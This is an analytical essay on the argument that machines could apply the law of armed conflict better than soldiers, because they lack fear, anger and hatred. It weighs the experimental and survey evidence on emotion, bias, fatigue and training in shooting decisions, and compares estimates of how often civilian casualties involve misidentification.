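# Emotion, moral intuition and the case for algorithmic targeting rules in armed conflict

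## What is the case for algorithmic targeting rules?

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, is the body of treaty and customary law that limits how states and armed groups may fight. Much of it concerns targeting, meaning whom and what an attacker may strike and how much harm to bystanders is too much. Soldiers and commanders apply these rules, sometimes within seconds and under fire. An algorithmic targeting rule states whom or what an attacker may strike precisely enough for a computer to apply it. Since the late 2000s, some roboticists, philosophers and lawyers have argued that computers could come to apply the law of targeting better than soldiers do, partly because computers feel no fear, anger or hatred.

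Most of the dispute is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Limited versions already exist. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose a system called Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). At United Nations talks in Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

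### The argument and its advocates

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the case in a 2009 book and condensed it a year later in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, based a version on the ideal of the rule of law in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation...* (2014). Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, discussed the psychology at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). They differ in emphasis, but their arguments can be combined into four premises and a conclusion. The right-hand column lists the later section that covers the evidence on each step.

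| Step | Question that tests it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Emotion distorts soldiers' judgement in combat. | What do fear, anger and hatred do to soldiers' judgement? How much wrongful killing do these emotions explain? Should moral intuition and loyalty guide decisions in war? |
| 2. Lawyers and engineers can state the rules of targeting precisely. | Can the law of targeting be written as an algorithm? |
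| 3. A machine can apply those rules without fear, anger or favour. | Are real targeting systems transparent and impartial? |
| 4. People design the rules in calmer conditions than those of battle. | Does the rule of law favour rules carried out by machines? |
| 5. So machines should apply the rules wherever they do so at least as well as soldiers. | What is lost when a weapon cannot feel compassion? Is killing by machine wrong even when it follows the right rules? |

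A reader can accept the claim about soldiers' emotions without supporting autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, a critic of these weapons whom Heller quotes, would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails and training them better. Heller answers that attempts to train biases out of soldiers have mostly failed. The case for machines also doesn't depend entirely on the claim about emotion, since a machine with good enough sensors might outperform even a perfectly calm soldier.

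The premise about calm design answers the worry that fallible people write the software. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, accepts that they do, but points out that programmers can work at leisure while colleagues check the code, overseers look for bias and interest groups give their views. In Heller's version, a soldier decides in the heat of battle, whereas a programmer decides beforehand, with time to deliberate. The drawback is that the programmer has never seen the street, the crowd or the man with the raised arm, and has to cover them all with a general rule.

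Advocates intend the conclusion to be conditional. MacIntosh asks only that machines do the job at least as well as fallible humans. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there would be strong moral reasons to use such weapons if they reliably obeyed the laws of war. Heller restated the comparative standard in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), saying that his case does not depend on machines reaching a fixed level of compliance. The First Additional Protocol, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Heller reads this as obliging a state to use an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers if doing so would reduce civilian casualties.

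The same machine could then pass or fail depending on which soldier it is compared with. Two critics whom Heller cites, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, describe the usual standard as a competent and conscientious human soldier. Heller has in mind someone closer to a frightened recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has just seen a friend die.

The advocates also disagree about how close the condition is to being met. Heller thinks it is only a matter of time. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written around 2013, Arkin expected success "not soon and not easily". Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium until research settles the matter, and wanted any eventual use limited to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, in wars between states with few civilians present.

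### The rules a machine would have to apply

Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only fighters and military objects, never civilians. A sniper may shoot a uniformed enemy soldier asleep far behind the front, but not the farmer in the next field. The farmer loses that protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, for instance by carrying ammunition to soldiers at the front. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) stresses that the rule governs uses of weapons more than weapons themselves. On that view, a weapon that could not distinguish the farmer from the soldier might still be lawful against a submarine in the open sea.

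Proportionality is the rule that an attack's expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to its expected military advantage. Suppose an enemy tank is parked against the wall of a pumping station that supplies a town with water. The tank is a lawful target, but an attack that wrecks the pumps may still be unlawful.

The short definition of military necessity used in *Fire and Forget* (MacIntosh, 2021) allows violence only to attain important military objectives. For example, gunners may destroy a bridge to stop an armoured column. Once the column has surrendered, shelling the barracks it left behind may gain nothing, in which case necessity does not justify it.

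A fighter is hors de combat when surrender, capture, wounds or sickness puts them out of the fight, and attackers must spare them. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands has this status even if opposing troops suspect a trick. The status lasts until the soldier does something hostile, such as reaching for the rifle again.

Rules of engagement are the orders a military gives its forces about when they may fire. They vary by mission and can be stricter than the law. Soldiers at a checkpoint might have orders to signal and then fire a warning shot before shooting at a car that does not stop.

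Some of these rules require much more judgement than others. Raised hands are a visible sign, and Heller treats identifying them as a task for image recognition, but a camera cannot detect whether harm is "excessive". The premise that people can state the rules precisely may therefore hold for only some of the law.

### Emotion, intuition and partiality

In their complaint about soldiers, the advocates conflate several things that psychologists and philosophers distinguish. Emotions such as fear and anger change what a person notices and how the person weighs it. An integral emotion arises from the decision at hand, as when a guard fears the man walking towards the gate. An incidental emotion arises from something else, as when the guard is still furious about a friend's death that morning. The fear may carry information, since the man may be dangerous. The anger carries no information about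 him, yet Heller cites research in which anger from one situation leads people to blame others who had no part in it. The advocates' argument is therefore stronger against incidental emotion. Arkin's main evidence, a 2006 US Army report on troops in Iraq, links anger to the mistreatment of civilians, but such a link does not show how often emotion misleads soldiers and how often it alerts them to danger.

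Moral intuition is a judgement of right or wrong made without conscious reasoning, as when a soldier sees a child holding a rifle and immediately feels that shooting would be wrong. Psychologists class it as Type 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, while Type 2 thinking is slow and deliberate. Heller cites an estimate that people make almost 95% of their decisions using Type 1 thinking, and he expects the share to be higher in combat. Type 1 thinking is not necessarily emotional, since a veteran may recognise an ambush instantly and still feel calm.

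Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight because of their relation to oneself, such as comrades or compatriots. A squad leader who calls an air strike on a house with a family inside, to spare the squad a dangerous search, is acting partially, even if he doesn't hate the family. MacIntosh lists partiality among the human failings that machines could avoid, alongside bias, weakness of will and exhaustion. But a machine without emotions can still be partial. A programmer could write a rule that counts one soldier from the programmer's own side as worth ten foreign civilians, and the machine would apply it without feeling anything. The claim that a weapon would act "without favour" therefore has to be justified separately, by the content of the rules and the people who choose them.

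### Arkin's reasons

Arkin's 2010 article lists six reasons to expect that robots may one day behave better in battle than soldiers:

1. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the identity of a target is uncertain. A commander can sacrifice it if need be.
2. Engineers will develop sensors that reveal more of the battlefield than human senses do, such as radar that penetrates walls.
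3. Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement or turn into anger and frustration.
4. A robot need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a probable factor in 1988, when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.
5. Electronic systems can combine more information from more sources, far faster than a person could, before any shot.
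6. A robot on a team with soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might discourage them.

Only one item concerns emotion itself. Better sensors and faster processing would be advantages even over a calm soldier, and a robot could monitor conduct without being armed. The point about self-protection is probably the most important for civilians. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching person is armed may be killed, but if a robot is destroyed while waiting, the loss is financial. Arkin sums up the change as a move from "shoot first, ask questions later" to "first do no harm".

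Even so, the benefit comes from having no person at the scene, so a remotely controlled robot offers it too, because its operator can wait just as long. The benefit also shrinks when soldiers are nearby. Arkin recommends deploying autonomous robots alongside soldiers, not in their place, and a robot that holds its fire then puts those soldiers at risk. Its designers would have to decide how much danger to their own side to accept to protect a possible civilian, which brings partiality back in.

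### The critics

According to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), supporters of autonomous weapons think the machines are less prone to error because they lack anger and fear, while critics think they are unfit for the task because they lack empathy and compassion. Human Rights Watch sided with the critics in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, arguing that a soldier needs emotions to read the intentions of others. *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, treats emotions as indispensable to moral reasoning and would limit artificial intelligence to supplementing human decisions.

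Other critics doubt that the rules can be written as code. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the values a commander weighs when judging proportionality are not fixed quantities. *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, a legal and ethical case for prohibition, disputes the claim that machines can follow rules more closely than people can. Another worry is that algorithms inherit the biases of the people and data behind them, so a biased rule repeats the same injustice at every use, even when it is applied precisely and without emotion.

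A last group objects to killing by machine however few errors the machine makes. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, wrote in 2016 that a human being should decide afresh each time whether to use lethal force, even if a machine were more accurate. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in the same year that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves because they fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), observe that many people find the idea of such weapons grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally who or what does the killing.

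### Advising, vetoing and selecting

An algorithm that contains targeting rules can advise, veto or select. An advisory algorithm gives a person information or a recommendation, and the person decides. Arkin mentions "ethical advisory systems" for soldiers as a welcome alternative to autonomous weapons. With a veto, a person chooses the target and the software blocks any attack that would break a coded rule. Arkin's ethical governor, a proposed component that checks a weapon's intended action against such rules, works this way, although he designed it for robots that choose their own targets. With selection, people define a class of targets and an area, and the weapon finds and attacks whatever fits. This practice predates the debate. Heller's example is the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the early 1960s and seeks out any submarine within its range.

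A mediocre algorithm that would endanger civilians if it selected targets can still protect them if it can only veto a soldier's attacks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a stressed soldier would wrongly attack 10% of the civilians who come into view, and that an algorithm would wrongly clear 20% of them for attack. If the algorithm selects the targets, the rate of wrongful attack doubles to 20%. If it only has a veto, a civilian is attacked only when both the soldier and the algorithm make an error. If their errors are independent, that happens in 2% of cases (0.10 × 0.20). If the algorithm makes an error whenever the soldier does, because the same toy gun fools both, the rate is 10%, no worse than the soldier alone.

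A veto will also block some lawful attacks, which may leave soldiers or the civilians they are defending exposed. And the calculation holds only if soldiers stay as careful as before. Heller reviews studies of automation complacency, the habit of trusting a computer's output uncritically, which affects experts as well as novices and persists despite warnings. If soldiers left all the checking to the software, the rate of wrongful attack in the example would rise to 20%, the same as if the algorithm had selected the targets.

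Advice has the opposite weakness, because people can ignore it. Arkin rightly cites the Vincennes case as a failure of human judgement under stress, but it also illustrates this weakness. Heller notes that the operators disregarded correct information from their own combat system that the airliner was climbing.

The argument from emotion gives good support for software that can veto a shot, and some support for software that advises. If anger and fear make soldiers shoot people they should spare, a veto addresses exactly that fault, because it can only prevent a shot. Letting software select targets needs further justification. Heller argues for it on the grounds that machine combat will become too fast for people to supervise, that nobody can control a swarm of weapons at once, and that attention fails during long monitoring. He therefore rejects meaningful human control, the proposed requirement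 that people keep enough understanding, time and power to direct or stop each use of force. He instead favours meaningful human certification, in which people approve the targets and test the weapon beforehand but don't supervise each attack. His points about speed and numbers, however, do not depend on emotion, because they would apply to a perfectly calm operator as well.

MacIntosh does offer one reason for selection that concerns emotion. He argues that a person who can recall a weapon at the last moment may do so out of squeamishness, and so fail to carry out a morally required killing. A veto cannot correct that, since it can only stop a soldier from firing. The law gives this argument little support because, as Heller himself points out, a soldier who declines to kill a lawful target has made an ethical choice and broken no rule of international humanitarian law.

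## What do fear, anger and hatred do to soldiers' judgement?

Researchers have tested parts of the advocates' first premise, that emotion distorts judgement in combat, in two ways. In shoot/don't-shoot experiments, people often have less than a second to decide whether to fire at a figure who may be armed or harmless. In surveys, deployed troops report how angry they feel and how they have treated civilians. The experiments test the decision that matters most for the law of war, but they can produce only mild fear, and most of the volunteers are police officers or students. The surveys reach soldiers in a real war, but the questions cover insults, kicks and broken property, not whom the soldiers shot.

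Someone may shoot the wrong person because they have trouble telling a gun from a phone (poor sensitivity) or because they are ready to fire on weak evidence (a low threshold). Psychologists separate these faults with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of armed people a subject shoots and F the share of unarmed people, and let z convert each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), and the threshold is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Both faults lead a soldier to shoot more harmless people, but a soldier with poor sensitivity also lets more attackers go, while one with a low threshold lets fewer go. Much of the evidence on fear and prejudice suggests that they lower the threshold.

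### Fear

Fear prepares a person to act before the facts are clear. According to attentional control theory, anxiety makes threatening cues stand out and weakens a person's ability to hold back a prepared response. A frightened guard who expects a gun will therefore fire on less evidence that there is one.

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot*, tested 36 police officers in the Netherlands with an average of almost 15 years' service. The officers faced a life-size video in which suspects suddenly appeared and either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. Each officer went through 48 encounters with a "shootback cannon" switched off and 48 with it switched on. When on, the cannon fired plastic pellets at the officer's legs during encounters with armed suspects. It hit each officer five to seven times, according to Tactical Science's *The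 Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the experiment.

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, Li and Cui's (2026) review of 15 eye-tracking studies, reports that the experienced officers shot 11.81% of the surrendering suspects with the cannon off, when they faced no pain, and 18.29% with it on. That is a rise of about 55%, although Heller quotes the original paper's statement that errors "almost doubled". On these figures, about two-thirds of the mistaken shootings under threat would have happened without the threat.

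Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, which showed almost no change in where they looked. Their mistaken shots were roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds faster than their correct ones. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on an expectation of threat than on what they could see. *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) found that officers under high threat fired sooner at an approaching suspect but judged the distance no differently, which fits that explanation.

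A lower threshold gives the shooter some protection, so it is not simply a malfunction. Suppose an officer shoots 95% of armed suspects (an invented figure) and 12% of surrendering ones. If sensitivity stays the same and the threshold falls until the officer shoots 18% of surrendering suspects, the share of armed suspects shot rises to about 97%. For every hundred suspects of each kind, the officer stops about two more attackers and shoots six more people who were surrendering. Someone who cares mainly about staying alive might accept that trade-off without feeling any fear. Because the cannon created danger as well as emotion, the experiment supports Arkin's point about self-protection at least as well as his point about emotion.

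Soldiers show a similar pattern. *Different profiles of decision making and physiology under varying levels of stress* (Gamble, Vettel and colleagues, 2018) tested trained military personnel on what Heller describes as a realistic shooting course for active-duty infantry. Under high stress the soldiers shot at more targets, friend or foe, which is what a lower threshold would produce. Heller says the researchers attributed this to the desire for self-preservation. He leaves out their more reassuring interpretation, that the soldiers' behaviour and heart-rate patterns were adaptive, and their suggestion that expert training helps to buffer the harm stress does to performance.

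Fear also worsens soldiers' aim. Heller reports that Nicky Nibbeling and colleagues (2014) found that experienced infantry shot 20 to 40% less accurately when highly anxious. In the cannon experiment, accuracy fell less, from 83.71% to 78.14%. Poor aim endangers civilians even when judgement is sound, because a soldier who correctly identifies a fighter may still hit the family behind him.

Experience may protect some people from the effects of danger. In an experiment that Li and Cui describe, members of a Dutch arrest team hit their targets about 81% of the time with or without the threat of return fire. But their reported anxiety rose only from 1.88 to 1.99, while that of ordinary officers rose from 3.07 to 4.65. This suggests that the test hardly frightened the arrest team, perhaps because of their training, because such teams select calm people, or both. The result therefore doesn't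 show that experts shoot well when they are frightened.

None of these percentages transfers directly to a battlefield. Error rates vary widely with the task. In the studies that Li and Cui review, experienced German officers made no mistaken shootings in one test, while novices in another shot 61.5% of the time when the suspect was holding a phone. Plastic pellets are also much less frightening than bullets, and the officers who faced the cannon were less anxious by temperament than the general population, so real danger could have a larger effect. It could also have a different effect. Heusler and Sutter (2022), in another paper called *Shoot or Don't Shoot*, cite research in which Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold their fire until an attack began.

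### Anger

Anger and fear can have opposite effects. *Freeze for action*, a review of the neurobiology of freezing under threat, links anxiety to persistent freezing and flight, and aggression to less freezing and a stronger tendency to fight. Heller cites research in which angry soldiers took more risks, noticed less of their surroundings, ignored new information and stuck to their existing preferences. Anger also encourages people to judge others' intentions by stereotypes. An angry squad that has decided a compound is hostile might therefore go on believing it after children walk out. Anger carried over from an earlier event makes this worse, because the people in the compound may have had nothing to do with that event.

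The main field evidence is the survey behind the Army report that Arkin cites. Between August and October 2006, the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, according to the Army's release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Mistreatment here meant needlessly damaging property or needlessly hitting or kicking someone. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants as those with low levels. High combat exposure and a positive screen for a mental-health problem were each associated with a difference of about the same size.

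On these figures, more than four in five of the angriest troops reported no mistreatment. The calmest group's rate can hardly have exceeded the 10% average, so the angriest group's rate, which was nearly twice the calmest group's, must have been below 20%. The 10% may be too low, however, because a later table of the soldiers' answers, in Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, gives 13% for needless damage to property alone and 6% for hitting or kicking.

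It is harder to tell whether anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers who fight more have more reason to be angry, and they also meet more civilians in tense situations. A simple comparison can therefore mislead, as it did in Warner and colleagues' 2008 survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade in Iraq. Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had 4.22 times the odds of having mistreated non-combatants, but the ratio fell to 1.00, meaning no difference, once the researchers adjusted for combat exposure, depression, time off base and demographics. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure still raised the odds by about 7%, so ten extra points roughly doubled them.

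MHAT IV's link with anger might shrink in the same way, but the published comparison is not adjusted like this. Warner and colleagues did not include anger in their model, and their estimates are imprecise because only 28 of their soldiers reported this kind of mistreatment. They also mention veterans who describe "intense and sometimes uncontrollable rage" after losing a close team member. If combat leads to mistreatment by making soldiers angry, adjusting for combat would hide part of anger's effect.

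Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, compared several possible causes of unethical conduct. They reported a beta for each, which is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome changes when that factor rises by one standard deviation. Aggression had the strongest association with unethical conduct (0.30), followed by witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13). The beta for PTSD was only 0.04. This supports the advocates better than MHAT IV's simple comparison does, but it concerns aggressive behaviour rather than the feeling of anger. A soldier who picks fights with comrades and also kicks civilians may be showing the same tendency in both cases, and the researchers asked whether unethical conduct was just a proxy for aggression.

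Anger therefore probably contributes to the abuse of civilians, although how much is uncertain. Its effect on targeting is even less clear. Kicking a detainee is a different failure from misidentifying a man on a roof, because the soldier who kicks usually knows that his victim is helpless.

### Hatred and prejudice

Of the three emotions, hatred has the least direct evidence. Researchers can frighten participants with a pellet cannon, but they can't ethically make soldiers hate an enemy and then test whom they shoot. MHAT IV comes closest, because it asked about attitudes. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, according to Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. More than a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life.

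These attitudes were far more common than reported mistreatment. Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, credited leadership, saying that troops who had bad thoughts did not act on them. One in ten admitted to mistreatment, so that was too generous, but most troops evidently did hold back. Contempt for a population may do harm when something removes that restraint, such as a friend's death or a sergeant who ignores abuse. MHAT IV's published findings do not show whether the troops who withheld respect were the same ones who reported mistreatment.

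Experiments on racial stereotypes come closer to targeting, but they do not measure hatred, since a person can associate a group with danger without disliking anyone in it. In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues published a set of video-game experiments in which participants briefly saw images of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects such as phones and wallets, and pressed a button to shoot or not. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well in both cases, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. The anxious officers' mistakes also came from a lower threshold for shooting.

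Heller describes the participants as police officers, but they were undergraduates and, in one experiment, adults from the general public. Correll and colleagues did test officers in a study published in 2007. Like civilians, the officers were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, but they showed less racial bias than civilians in whom they shot by mistake.

A more realistic test found the opposite. James, James and Vila (2016), in *Reverse Racism Effect*, put 80 patrol officers through deadly-force simulators, arguing that pressing buttons reveals little about behaviour on the street. The officers showed clear implicit bias against Black suspects, an automatic association they might not endorse. Yet they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. They may have been wary of the consequences of a racially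 charged mistake. If so, we can infer little from this result about a soldier abroad who expects no such scrutiny.

Recent studies have not settled the matter. In a 2025 experiment with 106 participants that Li and Cui review, responses followed stereotypes in the practice rounds, but in the main test people wrongly shot unarmed white targets more often, possibly because they were overcorrecting. In a 2023 virtual-reality study of 49 police trainees, those who strongly believed that races differ in their basic nature looked longer at Black suspects when under high stress, which was associated with more mistaken shootings. Trainees without that belief showed the opposite pattern. The sample was small, but the result suggests that fear does more harm when a person already has a mistaken idea of where the danger is.

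The evidence closest to war comes from Kevin Fleming and colleagues, who tested American military cadets in 2010. According to Heller, the cadets saw a white, Black or Middle Eastern face, then had to decide quickly whether to shoot at a man who held either a gun or an object such as a drill. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. The cadets were in a laboratory and in no danger, so the experiment shows that the stereotype could affect a snap decision, but not how often soldiers who have spent months among people in such clothing would make the same mistake. Heller thinks stereotypes are "quite likely" to affect soldiers' decisions in battle. That is a reasonable inference, but the police results show that such a bias can disappear or even reverse when the setting changes.

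### Fatigue and sleep loss

Some of the most alarming figures in this debate concern exhaustion rather than emotion. Heller cites a 2001 study by Rolf Larsen in which 59% of extremely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so it isn't clear how much of the 59% was due to lack of sleep and how much to obedience.

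Under the heading of negative emotions, Heller also describes experiments by Harris Lieberman and colleagues on Army Rangers and Navy SEALs. Their vigilance, reaction time, memory and reasoning deteriorated more than they would have with alcohol or sedatives. But the men had gone without sleep in extreme weather while doing hard physical work and enduring verbal abuse from superiors. The effect of stress therefore cannot be separated from the effects of the other hardships, and lack of sleep could account for much of the damage.

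Physical and mental fatigue have different effects. In *Physical Stress and Determinants of Shooting Performance Among Norwegian Special Forces Operators*, Buskerud, Abrahamsen and Solberg (2022) had 30 operators shoot before and after a 200-metre uphill run. After the run, they fired faster and their shots were more scattered, but they still hit the target 92% of the time. Mental fatigue seems to affect the decision to shoot. In one study that Heller cites, soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a demanding mental task were 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake.

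The cause of an error determines the remedy. A commander can reduce errors from exhaustion with shorter patrols and more sleep, but a soldier who is calm and exhausted is still dangerous. If advocates count these studies as evidence about emotion, they overstate what removing emotion would achieve. A machine would still have an advantage, but because it never tires, not because it lacks emotion. Calm crews also make mistaken attacks, and removing emotion would not prevent those either.

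### Where emotion helps

Fear makes people quicker as well as more careless. With the cannon on, officers took 467 milliseconds to shoot armed suspects, compared with 493 when it was off. That difference could matter. Heusler and Sutter describe an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while officers already aiming at them took 380 to respond. But the officers in the cannon experiment also aimed worse and shot more people by mistake when the cannon was on, so fear helped them only against people who really were armed.

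A short freeze may also help by delaying action while a person takes in what is happening. *Freeze for action* begins with a man attacking a Dutch police officer with a knife in 2007. She froze for a moment and then shot him dead. She might have escaped serious injury if she had fired at once, though more people might have been hurt if she had frozen longer. The threat to her was real, but if the man had been holding a phone, the same pause might have saved his life.

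High arousal doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement either. Li and Cui describe an exercise in which 44 officers faced an armed attacker and their heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats per minute. Officers who scanned the scene efficiently returned fire 85.5% of the time, compared with 50% for inefficient scanners, although heart rates rose by similar amounts in both groups. More of the efficient scanners had tactical training (72% against 53%), but they had not served longer.

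These benefits come mostly from integral emotion, such as fear of a man reaching into his jacket. Heller accepts that emotions can sometimes be useful guides, but he cites research in which vivid integral emotions overrode otherwise rational choices. So an emotion can be relevant to the situation and still lead to bad judgement. Compassion may also restrain a soldier, but it raises different questions.

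### Can training help?

Heller doubts that training can remove most of the harm that emotion does. If it could, the case for machines would be much weaker. He cites a US Army review which found that techniques such as "consider the opposite" require time that soldiers in combat rarely have. Research he surveys also suggests that telling people about their biases does little to reduce them, and that suppressing emotion impairs memory and can intensify the feeling. In a simulation of naval air defence, experienced officers made the same errors as novices.

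The best evidence against his pessimism comes from Iraq. After two surveys had found similar levels of misconduct, the American commander of a division there ordered a training programme, which Warner and colleagues evaluated in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Between December 2007 and January 2008, leaders at each level taught the level below them in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. They showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, including a rage attack on villagers and a soldier trying to tell whether a child is a fighter, and discussed what their own soldiers should do. Anonymous surveys before and about three months after the training gave these results:

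| Soldiers' answers | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3% | 2.6% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
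| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The changes in hitting or kicking and in ignoring the rules of engagement were small enough to be chance. The other changes were too large for that, but the training may not have caused all of them. Every soldier in the brigade had to take it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Soldiers whose commanders had just lectured them on ethics may also have become less willing to admit misconduct, although the anonymous forms would have reduced that pressure. A quieter spell of fighting could also have reduced misconduct. The trained group reported more combat experience, but the questions covered the whole deployment, so the answers do not show how intense the final three months were.

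Warner and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that conduct improved with time alone. In the larger 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse and were less willing to report a comrade. An improvement seven months or more into a deployment would therefore be surprising without some other cause, and the training is the most obvious candidate.

Heller's review and the results from Iraq are compatible, because they mostly concern different decisions. Soldiers have time to remember what their sergeant said before they smash a family's television, but not when they see a hand come out of a pocket and have to decide whether to shoot. The programme gives good reason to think that leaders can curb abuse, even among angry troops, but it does not show that they can prevent mistaken shootings.

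Police experiments on training for split-second shooting have had mixed results. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had some of their 27 officers practise against an opponent who shot back with soap cartridges. Before the training, anxiety worsened everyone's aim. Afterwards, it no longer affected the aim of those who had practised under fire. Decisions about whether to shoot were harder to improve. In a later experiment by the same group with 57 officers, three weeks of realistic practice did not significantly reduce mistaken shootings compared with a control group. Li and Cui report that threat raised the error rate from 9.74% to 16.51%, and that the effect persisted after the training.

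Teaching people where to look seems more promising. Martaindale (2021) randomly assigned 87 participants to practise spotting weapons or to do an unrelated visual task. After 20 minutes, the weapons group made about a third as many errors as the other group. Li and Cui add that the weapons group was no slower to decide. They had learned to look directly at the object in a person's hand. Heusler and Sutter gave police trainees 90 minutes of instruction and practice in watching the hands and hips, and their decisions in scenarios that called for shooting improved by 34%, compared with 12% after conventional training. *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance* reports further support for such training among officers firing live ammunition.

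These exercises mostly improve sensitivity, and neither Martaindale's nor Heusler and Sutter's trainees faced anything like the pellet cannon. Greater sensitivity might not help a frightened officer who fires before the object comes into view. Every study in Li and Cui's August 2026 review also concerns policing and comes from Europe or North America. It is unclear whether 20 minutes of practice would still help an infantryman after six months of patrols.

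Heller sees promise in one approach to emotion, changing the situation in which people decide, but he dismisses it for war, arguing that militaries do not choose the situations their soldiers face. That is true of an ambush, but commanders do choose how long a squad goes without rest, how much armour a guard post has and where drivers must stop. If cars approach a checkpoint at 36 kilometres an hour, moving its warning line 50 metres further out would give a frightened guard five more seconds to look at the driver, about ten times as long as the officers facing the cannon took to shoot.

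## How much wrongful killing do these emotions explain?

Removing fear, anger and hatred from combat would save only the civilians who die because of those emotions. Some die in crimes of passion, as when a soldier shoots prisoners after watching a friend bleed to death. Some die because soldiers honestly mistake them for fighters. Others die because a commander expected an attack on a lawful target to kill bystanders and judged the number proportionate. Some die because a government or an army ordered their deaths, or set goals that rewarded killing them.

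A machine that never gets angry would not commit a crime of passion. Whether it would prevent a misidentification depends on what caused the soldiers' mistake. It would change little for bystanders whom a commander expects to kill, because policy largely decides how many such deaths are acceptable. *Guest Post*, Gregory McNeal's summary of his research on US air strikes, reports that a planned strike in Iraq around 2005 needed the defence secretary's approval if planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, one expected casualty was enough. A calmer pilot would not have changed either threshold. If wrongful killing were ordered as policy, an unemotional machine would carry out the order.

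### What the casualty counts measured

Two American estimates make misidentification a leading cause of harm to civilians. Larry Lewis, writing for the research organisation CNA (2018), blamed it for about half of the civilian casualties, dead and wounded, that US forces caused in Afghanistan. McNeal blamed it for 70% of incidents. Neither figure is a share of civilian deaths. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) gives much lower figures for Iraq and Syria, based on more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes between 2014 and 2018. Khan had obtained the files by suing the Pentagon, and she visited many of the sites for the New York Times.

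| Source | What it counted | Share involving misidentification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNA | Civilians killed or wounded by US forces in Afghanistan | About half |
| McNeal | Pre-planned US operations that harmed civilians | 70% of incidents |
| Hathaway and Khan, military files | Strikes in Iraq and Syria that the military accepted had probably harmed civilians | 4% of cases |
| Hathaway and Khan, site visits | Strike sites that the New York Times visited | 17% of incidents, with nearly a third of the deaths and injuries |

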